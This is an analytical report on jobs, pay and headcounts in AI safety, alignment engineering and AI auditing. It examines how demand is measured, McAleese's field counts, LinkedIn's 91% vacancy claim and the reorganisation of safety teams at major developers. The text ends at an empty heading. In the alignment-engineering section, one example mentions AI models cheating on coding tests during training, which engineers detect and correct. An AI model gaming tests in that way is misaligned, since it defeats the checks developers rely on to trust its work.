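# Jobs and pay in AI safety, alignment engineering and AI auditing: what the evidence shows about demand

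## What counts as an AI safety or AI audit job, and how demand is measured

AI safety is work that aims to stop AI systems from causing harm. The people who do it work for companies that train AI models, non-profit research groups, banks and hospitals that use AI products, and firms paid to inspect those products. Employers seem to want many more of them and to pay them very well, judging by published figures such as a 91% rise in AI safety vacancies on LinkedIn and a 45% pay advantage for alignment specialists. The US government has no occupation code for these jobs, so the figures rely on private data and on each author's definition of the field, and these definitions vary widely.

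### Four kinds of work

Alignment engineering is technical work to make AI models behave as their makers intend. It includes training methods, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). The typical employer is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An alignment engineer might write coding tests that a new model could pass by cheating, run them on each version during training, and change the training when the model cheats. These jobs are often hard to identify by title. AI labs commonly hire people as "member of technical staff", and an alignment engineer can share that title with a colleague who only makes the model run faster. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) places the role between advanced research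 and full-stack engineering.

A research scientist at a non-profit may do technical work very similar to that at an AI developer, but without a product to ship. A typical job is to test whether another organisation's model could help someone break into a computer network, and to publish the result for developers and governments. Grants and donations fund this work. Non-profits have no shares to offer, so comparing their salaries with a developer's total compensation (salary plus bonus and company shares) gives quite a different result from comparing them with the developer's salaries alone.

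An AI governance role manages the legal, ethical and operational risks of an organisation's use of AI. Most of these organisations don't build their own models. For example, at an insurer that buys a system to sort claims, the AI governance manager keeps a register of every AI tool in use, questions the vendor about its data, writes an impact assessment before launch and determines which decisions a person must still make. The manager may also be the privacy officer, which makes the job hard to count.

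An AI auditor, working inside or outside the organisation, examines an AI system or its controls against a stated standard and reports the result. In a typical assignment, the auditor uses a hiring tool's records to calculate the share of applicants from each group that the tool passed, compares the shares with the standard and signs a report. Auditing is one part of AI assurance, the wider market for testing, auditing, certifying and evaluating AI systems.

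The word "safety" also covers jobs beyond these. At an AI company, a child-safety policy manager writes rules on how a chatbot should treat minors, moderators review conversations that users have flagged, and security engineers protect the model files from theft. Strictly defined, an AI safety role is a job whose main task is to prevent harm from AI systems, but reasonable people will disagree about which of these three qualify. A hypothetical developer with 40 alignment engineers, 20 child-safety staff, 60 moderators and 80 security engineers could be said to employ 40 safety workers or 200, and either count is accurate if the author gives the definition. The definition also affects growth rates. If the company doubles its moderation team and hires nobody else, the wide count rises by 30% and the narrow count doesn't change.

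Job titles give little help in deciding which jobs count. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied job postings in "responsible AI", an umbrella term for work on the ethical and social effects of AI. They searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, using phrases such as "AI ethics lead" and "fairness researcher". They found so few relevant postings that they added others from referrals and mailing lists. The final set had 79 postings from companies and non-profits, most of which fell into seven occupations.

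| Occupation | Postings | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, explainability, safety, alignment, privacy and auditability |
| Policy or social researcher | 14 | Impact assessments; turning regulation into company practice |
| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | Tools that check systems for bias, safety and alignment problems |
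| Manager | 7 | Bringing responsible-AI practice into products; launching ethics programmes |
| Director | 4 | Company-wide strategy for AI principles |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting laws and dealing with regulators |

The remaining postings included two data ethicists, two dataset leads, a communication specialist, a user-interface designer and one safety specialist, whose job was to find failures in systems that use large language models. The 24 technical researcher postings might have been for work on alignment or on privacy, because Rismani and Moon put both in the same group. Auditor is not one of the seven occupations, although many of the data scientist postings asked for familiarity with auditing machine learning models. Most technical researcher postings asked for a PhD in computer science or a related field, while none of the policy analyst postings named a degree.

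The sample is small, comes only from English-language advertisements in North America and Europe, and ends eight months before the release of ChatGPT. It is good evidence of variety but no use as a count of jobs, and it is not presented as one.

### Occupations without a code

US statisticians sort workers by the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose current version dates from 2018. Every federal agency that publishes occupational data must use it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. O\*NET, a federal database based on the SOC, lists tasks and skills for 923 occupations. When Rismani and Moon searched it for terms such as "ethics", "machine learning" and "privacy", they found data scientists, database architects and information security analysts, but no machine learning engineers or AI ethics managers.

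Little has changed since. O\*NET's update log, *What's New?*, which runs to October 2026, still gives a total of 923 occupations for December 2025 and lists no new occupation for AI safety or AI auditing. O\*NET adds new job titles as alternate titles under existing occupations. In February 2026 it used employers' advertisements to revise the alternate titles for 635 occupations.

Official statistics count workers whose job has no occupational code of its own under a related occupation. O\*NET's definition of *Data Scientists* includes using machine learning to analyse large datasets, so it could cover someone who runs evaluations at a frontier developer. An alignment engineer might be counted as a software developer, and an AI governance manager as a compliance officer. These occupations can be so large that changes in the number of specialists are hard to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics'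 *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects growth of 267,700 jobs, or 15.8%, for software developers, which implies about 1.7 million of them in 2024. A thousand alignment engineers would make up 0.06% of that total, so even a doubling of their number in a year would be too small to notice in the official tables.

The same publication projects 33.5% growth for data scientists and 28.5% for information security analysts. Neither group consists mainly of safety staff, so using either figure as a forecast for AI safety would be wrong. The Bureau has no occupational code for alignment engineers or AI auditors, so it cannot report how many there are in the country, their median wage, their unemployment rate or where they live.

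When an occupation has no category of its own, statisticians can try to count it by combining existing industry and occupation codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for "green jobs", using codes that ranged from restaurants to construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data*. The work stopped in 2013 when automatic budget cuts took effect. AI safety jobs would be harder to count this way, because no combination of existing codes separates people who work on a model's safety from those who work on its commercial appeal.

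The SOC is under revision, and the Office of Management and Budget opened the process to public comment in June 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 and first use for 2028, but gives no date yet for the notice of initial recommendations. Even if the revision creates an AI safety or AI audit occupation, official data on it will cover only 2028 onward.

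Europe's counterpart is ESCO, a multilingual classification of skills and occupations that the European Commission maintains. It had 3,008 occupations and 13,890 skills when Rismani and Moon searched it in 2022. It did somewhat better, with entries for computer vision engineers, designers of intelligent systems and data protection officers, but they still judged that it represented the new AI ethics occupations poorly.

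Private firms fill the gap. Lightcast, which collects and sells labour market data, has condensed more than 20 million raw job titles into a list of over 75,000. A list that long can include a new title soon after employers start using it, whereas the SOC is revised only about every ten years. But each firm decides which titles or skills make an "AI job", so two firms' totals may not cover the same people.

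### Postings, hires, headcount and pay

Four measures are commonly used to estimate demand. One is the number of postings, or published job advertisements. Postings are plentiful and quick to collect, so most of the large numbers come from them. For example, LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that AI postings in the US had roughly doubled since 2023. But a posting may lead to one hire, several or none. Some are ghost postings, which advertise jobs that the employer does not currently intend to fill. Others advertise an existing job again because the person who held it has left.

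Postings also miss jobs that no one advertises. Many of the 14 practitioners whom Rismani and Moon interviewed had created their own roles, and small companies often bring in outside consultants or auditors for this expertise. Postings also don't count existing staff whom employers retrain, who could be doing a large part of the AI governance work in ordinary companies.

The best recent study of AI postings, *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026), used a random sample of ten million US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. The sample came from Lightcast's database, which gathers advertisements from about 65,000 sources and removes duplicates. The study counted a posting as an AI job if it named at least one of 279 AI skills. By that definition, AI jobs rose from 1% to 1.5% of all postings before late 2022 to nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025. This is strong evidence that employers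 ask for AI skills more often, but the share also rises when other employers stop advertising.

Hires are closer to what most people mean by demand, since someone offered a job and someone took it. No public register records hires by job title, so analysts infer them from online profiles, as LinkedIn does with millions of member profiles in its ranking of the fastest-growing jobs for young workers. "It's measuring momentum for these job titles," the company's economist Kory Kantenga told CBS. AI engineer topped the ranking, and LinkedIn reported that it has also overtaken machine learning engineer as the most common AI role on the site. Because the data track titles, some of that change may be the same work under a newer name. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* also reports 639,000 AI-related job postings in the US between 2023 and 2025, of which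 75,000 were for AI engineers. These figures don't show how many of the 75,000 postings led to a hire, and dividing one series by the other wouldn't either.

Headcount is the number of people in a job at a given time, often measured in full-time equivalents. It changes by hires minus departures, so a safety team of 40 that hires 12 people in a year while 10 leave has grown by two, though it may have advertised a dozen jobs. Headcount is the best measure of how much labour a field uses, but it doesn't include unfilled posts. A team that stops growing may have run out of money or candidates, and headcount alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

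Pay should rise when employers compete for too few people, so a rising pay premium is a useful sign of scarcity. High pay is a weaker sign, because rich employers, expensive cities and long training all raise pay even without scarcity. Pay data are also incomplete. Only about 36% of the postings in the sample that Castaneda and colleagues used included a salary, and posted ranges usually leave out shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company.

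A shortage exists when employers cannot fill posts at the pay they offer. None of the four measures can establish a shortage alone. Many vacancies may only mean that people change jobs often, and a small number of specialists may be all that employers want. Writers on AI work easily confuse these conditions with a shortage. Castaneda and colleagues call the talent shortage "acute" in their review of earlier research, but their data do not directly measure scarcity, as they acknowledge in their discussion.

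### The raw pay gap and the adjusted premium

The raw pay gap is the difference in average or median pay between two groups of jobs. In LinkedIn's August 2026 figures, the typical AI posting in the US lists about $177,000 and the typical non-AI posting $80,000, so the AI posting lists about 121% more.

The adjusted premium is the pay difference that remains after experience, education, industry, place and similar factors are held constant. Economists usually estimate it with a wage regression:

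ln(pay) = a + bD + controls

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and D equals 1 for an AI posting and 0 for any other. The controls are the factors held constant, and a is the baseline. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the coefficient b measures a proportional gap. Expressed as a percentage, that gap is exp(b) − 1.

With no controls, the equation gives the raw gap. The logarithm of 2.21 is about 0.79, and exp(0.79) − 1 is about 121%. Castaneda and colleagues controlled for the education and experience that each posting asked for, and for industry, state and year. Their coefficients for the years after 2022 are around 0.28, and exp(0.28) − 1 is about 32%. They describe the premium at the end of 2025 as almost 30%. They seem to have read the coefficient directly as a percentage, a common shortcut that understates a premium of this size by a few points. With either figure, the adjusted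 premium is roughly a quarter of the raw one.

With a premium of 32%, the fair comparison for a $177,000 AI posting is a non-AI posting at about $134,000, which shrinks the gap from $97,000 to $43,000. This calculation combines one number from each source, so it is only an illustration.

Most of the difference between 121% and 30% comes from who is in the comparison group. Non-AI postings include jobs for shop assistants, drivers and care workers. Only about 24% of all the advertisements in the *Pay and Beyond* sample specified a bachelor's degree or higher, whereas over 90% of AI workers on LinkedIn have one. The raw gap therefore compares graduates in a well-paid industry with everyone else, and includes pay differences that come from education and industry rather than AI.

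The definitions of an AI job also differ. LinkedIn's analysis ranks AI occupations, such as Head of AI or AI engineer. Castaneda and colleagues count any posting with a single AI skill, so a marketing job that mentions machine learning qualifies. The threshold can change the result considerably. In Lightcast figures reported by Fortune (2025), advertised salaries were 28% higher for postings with AI skills and 43% higher for those with at least two. Pay also varies within LinkedIn's group. According to Axios, median listed pay ranges from $51,000 for a data annotator, who labels examples for training models, to $223,000 for a member of technical staff. The annotator's figure is well below the $80,000 for non-AI work. A change in the mix of annotators and technical staff would therefore change the "typical" AI salary even if pay for each job stayed the same.

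Some of the 30% adjusted premium in *Pay and Beyond* probably still reflects differences between jobs. The paper's wage equation does not control for occupation, so within one industry and state it can compare a machine learning engineer with a human resources manager whose job requires the same years of experience and level of degree. It also doesn't account for pay differences between cities in the same state, such as San Francisco and Fresno. The premium rose most in small and medium-sized firms, and Castaneda and colleagues acknowledge that an AI role may differ more from the usual posting at a small firm than from one at a large firm.

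After 2022 the AI pay premium was about 35% among postings that did not mention remote work and about 18% among those that did. Employers may offer remote work in place of some salary, or the firms that offer it may be different in other ways. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 121% and the 30% both describe AI jobs in general, because neither LinkedIn nor Castaneda and colleagues separate safety staff from the rest. A premium for AI skills applies to safety work only to the extent that the work requires those skills. An alignment engineer needs them, but an AI governance manager may not. To estimate a safety premium, D would have to mark safety jobs, and the result would depend heavily on the comparison group. Comparing an alignment engineer with workers in all jobs would count the AI industry's pay as part of the safety premium, while the premium could be zero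 or negative relative to other engineers with the same experience at the same developer.

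## Counts of the people who work in AI safety

The most detailed public headcounts of AI safety workers come from Stephen McAleese, who posted them in 2022 and 2025 on web forums popular in the field. He counted about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, of whom 300 were technical and 100 non-technical, and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 were technical and 500 non-technical. A rise in headcount means that more jobs were funded and filled, which a rise in vacancies does not show. But both totals are sums of guesses about individual organisations, and McAleese's list of organisations changed a lot between the two counts.

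### How McAleese counted

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This definition excludes work on biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and probably most moderators and child-safety staff at AI companies. He classed machine learning or conceptual research directly about safety as technical work, and governance, policy and studies of the field itself as non-technical work. He counted research engineers and analysts as researchers, and two half-time workers as one full-time equivalent (FTE).

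He then listed organisations and gave each a best guess, a lower bound, an upper bound and a confidence rating. He preferred staff pages as a source, followed by asking people who worked there. He also counted authors; for DeepMind, he counted the names on publications with a safety tag. LinkedIn's employee estimates were his last choice.

The technical table lists 197 people at 21 organisations and another 80 under "Other", a row for independent researchers, students and trainees. McAleese built that row by hand after a commenter noticed double counting. His first version had counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, as a separate group, although several of the best-known ones already worked at organisations on the list.

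He estimated that 277 people did technical work (range 99 to 558) and 86 did non-technical work (range 41 to 203), and rounded these totals up to 300 and 100. Each range runs from the sum of his lower bounds to the sum of his upper bounds, so the true number could be near either end only if most of his guesses were wrong in the same direction. Other estimates of technical workers at the time were mostly lower, from about 50 in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours had estimated about 300 people of both kinds, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

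For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He also had data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs. The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, or 604 FTEs without the three organisations that had closed. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation non-profit METR with 31, and Google DeepMind with 30. His non-technical total is 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, led by the European AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40. The 2025 tables have no ranges for these estimates.

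### What growth rate the two counts imply

In the rounded figures, the number of technical staff doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The rounding matters because McAleese rounded the 2022 figures up.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth, rounded totals | Annual growth, unrounded totals | McAleese's fitted model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277, rounded to 300 | 604, rounded to 600 | 26% | 30% | 21% |
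| Non-technical | 86, rounded to 100 | 500 | 71% | 80% | About 30% |
| Total | 363, rounded to 400 | 1,104, rounded to 1,100 | 40% | 45% | None |

The fitted rates are lower because McAleese based them on the 2025 list alone, not on his two counts, and assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff in every year since it opened. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started, and Anthropic as having 40 in every year since 2021. This method leaves out growth within organisations and makes the early totals too high, which flattens the curve. The curve also starts in 2010, so it averages a slow decade with the faster growth after 2020.

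In 2022 he had made nearly the opposite assumption, that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero to its current size. That model gave growth of 28% a year for technical researchers. Because the two rates rest on different assumptions, the fall from 28% to 21% is not evidence that the field slowed down. The 2022 curve projected 484 technical FTEs in 2025, 120 fewer than he later counted.

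McAleese's non-technical model is a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time. For example, 40 new people are 40% of 100 but 10% of 400. His growth figure of about 30% can only be an average over some period, and he doesn't state which.

A better check is to match the organisations in the 2022 and 2025 tables and see where the additional people work. The published non-technical table adds up to 489 rather than 500 because it lists only 45 of the 49 organisations.

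| Where the 2025 FTEs work | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 223 (197 in 2022) | 166 (76 in 2022) |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were not named then | 143 | 128 |
| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The combined staff of the technical organisations that McAleese named in 2022 grew by only 13% in three years, or about 4% a year. Anthropic went from 15 people to 40, and Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, went from 4 to 30. The other 19 shrank from a combined 178 to 153. Some of that decline is probably error in the guesses, but it's hard to see a general hiring boom at established groups in these numbers. Most of the measured growth was at new organisations.

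The 143 technical FTEs at older organisations are harder to interpret, because some of them may be in the "Other" row for 2022. If none were, and the organisations were already their present size, the 2022 total should have been 420, and growth was only 13% a year. It would be just as reasonable to drop the "Other" row from 2022, because the 2025 list has almost no independent researchers, and growth would then be 45% a year. The 26% is a sensible middle figure, but McAleese's data can't narrow the range much.

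The 71% growth rate for non-technical staff is much less reliable, because the 2022 count left out some organisations that already existed. These organisations account for 128 FTEs in the 2025 total, including 48 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. Adding all 128 to the 2022 count raises it to 214 and lowers growth to about 32% a year, close to the fitted rate. The 2025 list also includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20 FTEs, whereas the 2022 list was mainly of researchers.

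Government bodies account for a good part of the real increase. The UK institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together have 135 of the 433 FTEs at organisations that started in 2023 or later. These jobs depend on public budgets, so they are weak evidence of what companies will pay for.

### Objections from people in the field

Commenters found both overcounts and undercounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, a smaller group than the people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research in departments that don't use the label. The same commenter said the count clearly missed Chinese research groups, and estimated that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 in the table. McAleese had put the centre at 25 in 2022,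 so the fall of 15 in his data may be mostly a change in his estimate.

McAleese accepted the main point. He wrote that his total leaves out a language-model researcher who divides the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and he considered adding an "Other" category for such people. When another commenter listed missing organisations, he replied that he had not come across them and would work on including them. He also corrected the entry for Apart Research, which had appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and now has one row with 30.

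Other entries were too high. The 2025 table lists 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. On that basis, the centre would have grown from 4 FTEs in 2022 to about 6, not 25. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and may have overestimated some. One commenter on the 2022 count thought that about 55 non-technical researchers was more accurate than McAleese's initial 93. McAleese then removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut several other entries.

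Several readers were surprised by how few people McAleese counted at the big developers. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with his estimate of 30. McAleese explained that he had included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from their research agendas and publications. He conceded that he might have undercounted companies that had grown quickly, and that many more employees might work on safety some of the time. The big developers are probably the largest gap in the count, since they have the most money to hire.

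One commenter argued that McAleese's 2025 count of technical researchers should probably be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs, because each new count seemed to find people who had been in the field for years. In 2022 McAleese had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but in 2025 he put it above 100. He explained that he had found more organisations and had started assuming that each one's size was constant. Only the first reason supports the commenter's argument. The constant-size assumption inflates the 2016 figure without implying that the 2025 count misses anyone, and McAleese agreed with another critic that his figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high. The 50% to 100% correction is therefore not well founded, though the academics and company staff missing from the 2025 count also suggest that it is too low.

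Wider definitions give much larger totals. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-written wiki page, attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including researchers at large developers and universities. That fits McAleese's figure of 1,100 if most of the additional people do safety work part time or under another name.

One commenter guessed that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. A safety field growing by 26% a year is adding jobs quickly but may still be shrinking as a share of the industry.

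### Safety staff at the developers

A March 2026 count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson covers only four companies, and she called it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she found that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) worked full time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

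McAleese's 2025 tables list 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI. Olson's figure from about six months later is 200, eight times as high. OpenAI cannot plausibly have hired 175 safety specialists in that time without anyone noticing, so most of the difference must come from how each source defines safety staff. Olson's count might include people who build content filters, test products for misuse or write usage policies, who do safety work in a broad sense but do not research existential risk. Mentat similarly complains that the column's total has no clear definition. A growth rate calculated from McAleese's 2025 figure and Olson's 2026 figure would therefore be meaningless.

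None of the four companies seems to publish regular headcounts of its safety staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead estimates the share of each company's publications that concern safety and how it changes over time. The comparison is shaky, as the analysis acknowledges, because Google DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about what it posts. The confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. A company could also raise its safety share by publishing less about its products, without hiring anyone.

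### What happened to the teams that closed

A safety team's size often becomes public only when journalists report on a reorganisation. These reports also give some idea of whether the jobs last.

Microsoft is the clearest case of job losses. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, as Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules for AI.

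Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to a report that month in The Information. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta did not publish the team's size. The members kept their jobs, but it's unclear how many continued to do the same work.

The best-known safety team that OpenAI has closed is Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. It had about 20 people, according to Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the team's remaining work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work after him, did the same in August. In October the policy researcher Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on preparing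 for human-level AI, and moved its members to other teams.

OpenAI also lost safety staff outside those teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. He said they were "being increasingly marginalized". Kokotajlo had resigned over safety, so he was a critic and no longer had access to staff records, but few others have given any figure for departures.

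OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, left that month. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company named Saachi Jain interim head while it looked for a permanent one, and that it had placed safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

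The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that separate leaders now handle biological risk, cybersecurity and other areas, and report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. CTech reports that OpenAI presents the change as a deeper integration of safety into development, while Constantin objects that no single team now has a complete view. The team's size was not disclosed.

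Four senior people still left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026): Heidecke; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission before becoming chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. OpenAI filled Heidecke's post from within, so the number of safety leaders fell by less than the number of departures.

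In early September 2026 Google moved a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that they would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports fears that the move would reduce the team's access. In April 2024 Google had moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

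Smaller organisations closed too. McAleese's 2025 list includes three technical groups that ended in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, and the technical research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Together they had 25 FTEs, or 4% of the technical total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also appears in the non-technical table, as an advocacy group with five FTEs.

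### Why headcount hides turnover

A net headcount would show very little of this movement between companies and teams. When the safety researchers Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total for the field did not change. When a company divides a team of 20 among its product groups, nobody is hired or fired, but the total falls by 20 if an analyst stops counting those people. Counts taken before and after September 2026 would show 90 fewer responsibility staff at Google DeepMind but no change across Google as a whole.

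Headcount hides even more when employers replace people who leave, because it changes only by the difference between hires and departures. If OpenAI had hired 14 people to replace the 14 whose departure Kokotajlo described, the count would still have been 30, even though nearly half of the people would have been new.

McAleese's method is especially likely to miss this, because he counts each organisation at one date and assumes the same size for earlier years. The closures suggest that large developers more often reassign safety staff than dismiss them, and that leaders are more likely to leave. But news reports favour well-known companies and people, and they rarely follow the staff who moved. Finding out how long the jobs last would require tracking individual careers. MATS, a very selective programme, does a little of this, and reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went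 on to work in AI safety. That figure doesn't show how many were still in the field a few years later.

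## LinkedIn's 91 percent rise in AI safety vacancies, and other counts of postings

Counts of job advertisements can reflect some of the turnover that headcounts miss, because employers advertise to replace people who leave as well as to expand. They also tend to give higher growth rates. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said at the company's Talent Connect conference in autumn 2026 that AI safety vacancies had risen 91% in twelve months, whereas McAleese's count of technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year. But LinkedIn did not say how many vacancies this represented, so the percentage could describe a few dozen advertisements or tens of thousands.

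### What LinkedIn announced

LinkedIn published the 91% figure in its announcement of Hiring Assistant 2, an AI agent for recruiters, in a paragraph on why recruiters need the product. *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the launch on 30 September, and a press-release service carried the announcement the next day. The company wrote that in the past year "AI safety roles have increased 91%", AI forensic analyst roles were up 169%, and demand for "forward-deployed experts" had grown 226%. Forensic analysts investigate how AI systems behaved, and forward-deployed experts build AI into a customer's own systems. LinkedIn gave no definition, country or starting number for any of the three percentages.

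It is also unclear whether the 91% counts jobs advertised or jobs filled. LinkedIn has data on both, and it wrote "roles" and "demand" rather than "postings". A 91% rise in people starting AI safety jobs would be much stronger evidence of demand than the same rise in advertisements.

The word "vacancies" comes from press coverage. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits another website, attributes the 91% to Shapero's conference talk and describes it as growth in the number of vacancies. That reading is probably right, because the announcement is about what employers are looking for, but it relies on a second-hand account.

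InternetUA gives four examples of these jobs: a data scientist on a safety team at OpenAI, an analyst at Anthropic who enforces safety rules, including those that protect children, a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google, and a programme manager in governance, risk and compliance at Meta. The article doesn't make clear whether LinkedIn or a journalist chose them. If they reflect LinkedIn's category, it is a wide one. McAleese's narrow definition would exclude the Google and Meta jobs and probably the Anthropic one. The Meta job might equally count as "AI ethics", a label that the job site Ladders has tallied (Royle, 2026, *The hottest new job pays over $200k*). The 91% and McAleese's 26% therefore probably describe different groups of people, and the difference between them is not evidence that vacancies are growing faster than staff.

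LinkedIn also chose which categories to publicise. It tracks 42,000 skills, according to *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* (Rijo, 2026), and in a list that long some small, new categories will have doubled in almost any year. A company that sells recruiting software has a reason to pick those, because it argues that the job market is changing too fast for recruiters to follow without help. The percentages may well be correct, but they describe the fastest-growing categories.

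LinkedIn's other recent figures on AI jobs are similarly hard to check. In January 2026 Shapero (2026), then the company's chief operating officer, gave a total of 1.3 million new jobs in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*. By October the company's figure was almost 2 million over three years. The increase of almost 700,000 could reflect new jobs, a later period or a wider definition. Rijo points out that when LinkedIn repeated the 2 million figure in a data release on 27 October, it gave no period, place or method.

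### Why the starting number matters

A 91% rise in vacancies could be an increase from 11 to 21, which one company could account for by opening a ten-person team, or an increase from 11,000 to 21,000, which would probably have required hundreds of employers to change their plans.

The small counts are also much noisier. If vacancies appear independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the growth ratio is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two counts. For a rise from 11 to 21, that is 0.37, which gives a 95% interval for the underlying growth of about −8% to +296%, so demand might not have grown at all. For a rise from 11,000 to 21,000, the interval is only +87% to +95%. Real vacancies arrive in clusters, because companies hire whole teams at once, so the true uncertainty is larger in both cases.

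New job titles produce the most extreme percentages. *AI Hiring Boom Pushes FDE Jobs Higher, but Questions Remain* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports, using data from the job site Indeed, that Indian postings for forward-deployed engineers rose 1,807% in the year to June 2026. A rise from 15 postings to 286, about 19-fold, would produce that percentage.

Percentage growth usually slows as the base gets larger, even when demand remains strong. According to LinkedIn's October release, for example, the share of postings that require AI literacy rose by roughly 65% in each of the past two years and is now more than ten times its 2023 level. Two rises of 65% multiply the share by only 2.7 (1.65²), so it must have risen by some 270% (about 3.7-fold) before that, when fewer employers were asking for the skill.

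Some counts give the earlier total from which the percentage change is calculated. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from 320,210 in the same months of 2025. The drop of 84,424 postings is too large to be chance. The firm removed duplicates and sorted postings by the work they described rather than by job title.

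Relabelling existing jobs could easily produce a figure like LinkedIn's. If a category called "AI safety" had 1,000 postings last year, employers could raise it by 91% by adding the label to just 910 existing security jobs, equal to about 0.4% of the cybersecurity postings that CyberSN counted. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a wide definition of AI safety already includes such jobs, and the label has become more attractive to employers and applicants.

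LinkedIn reported in August that US AI postings had doubled since 2023, which is growth of about 26% a year over three years. If the 91% rise covers the US and counts postings in the same way, AI safety vacancies grew more than three times as fast as AI vacancies in general. LinkedIn could confirm this by publishing the two series together.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

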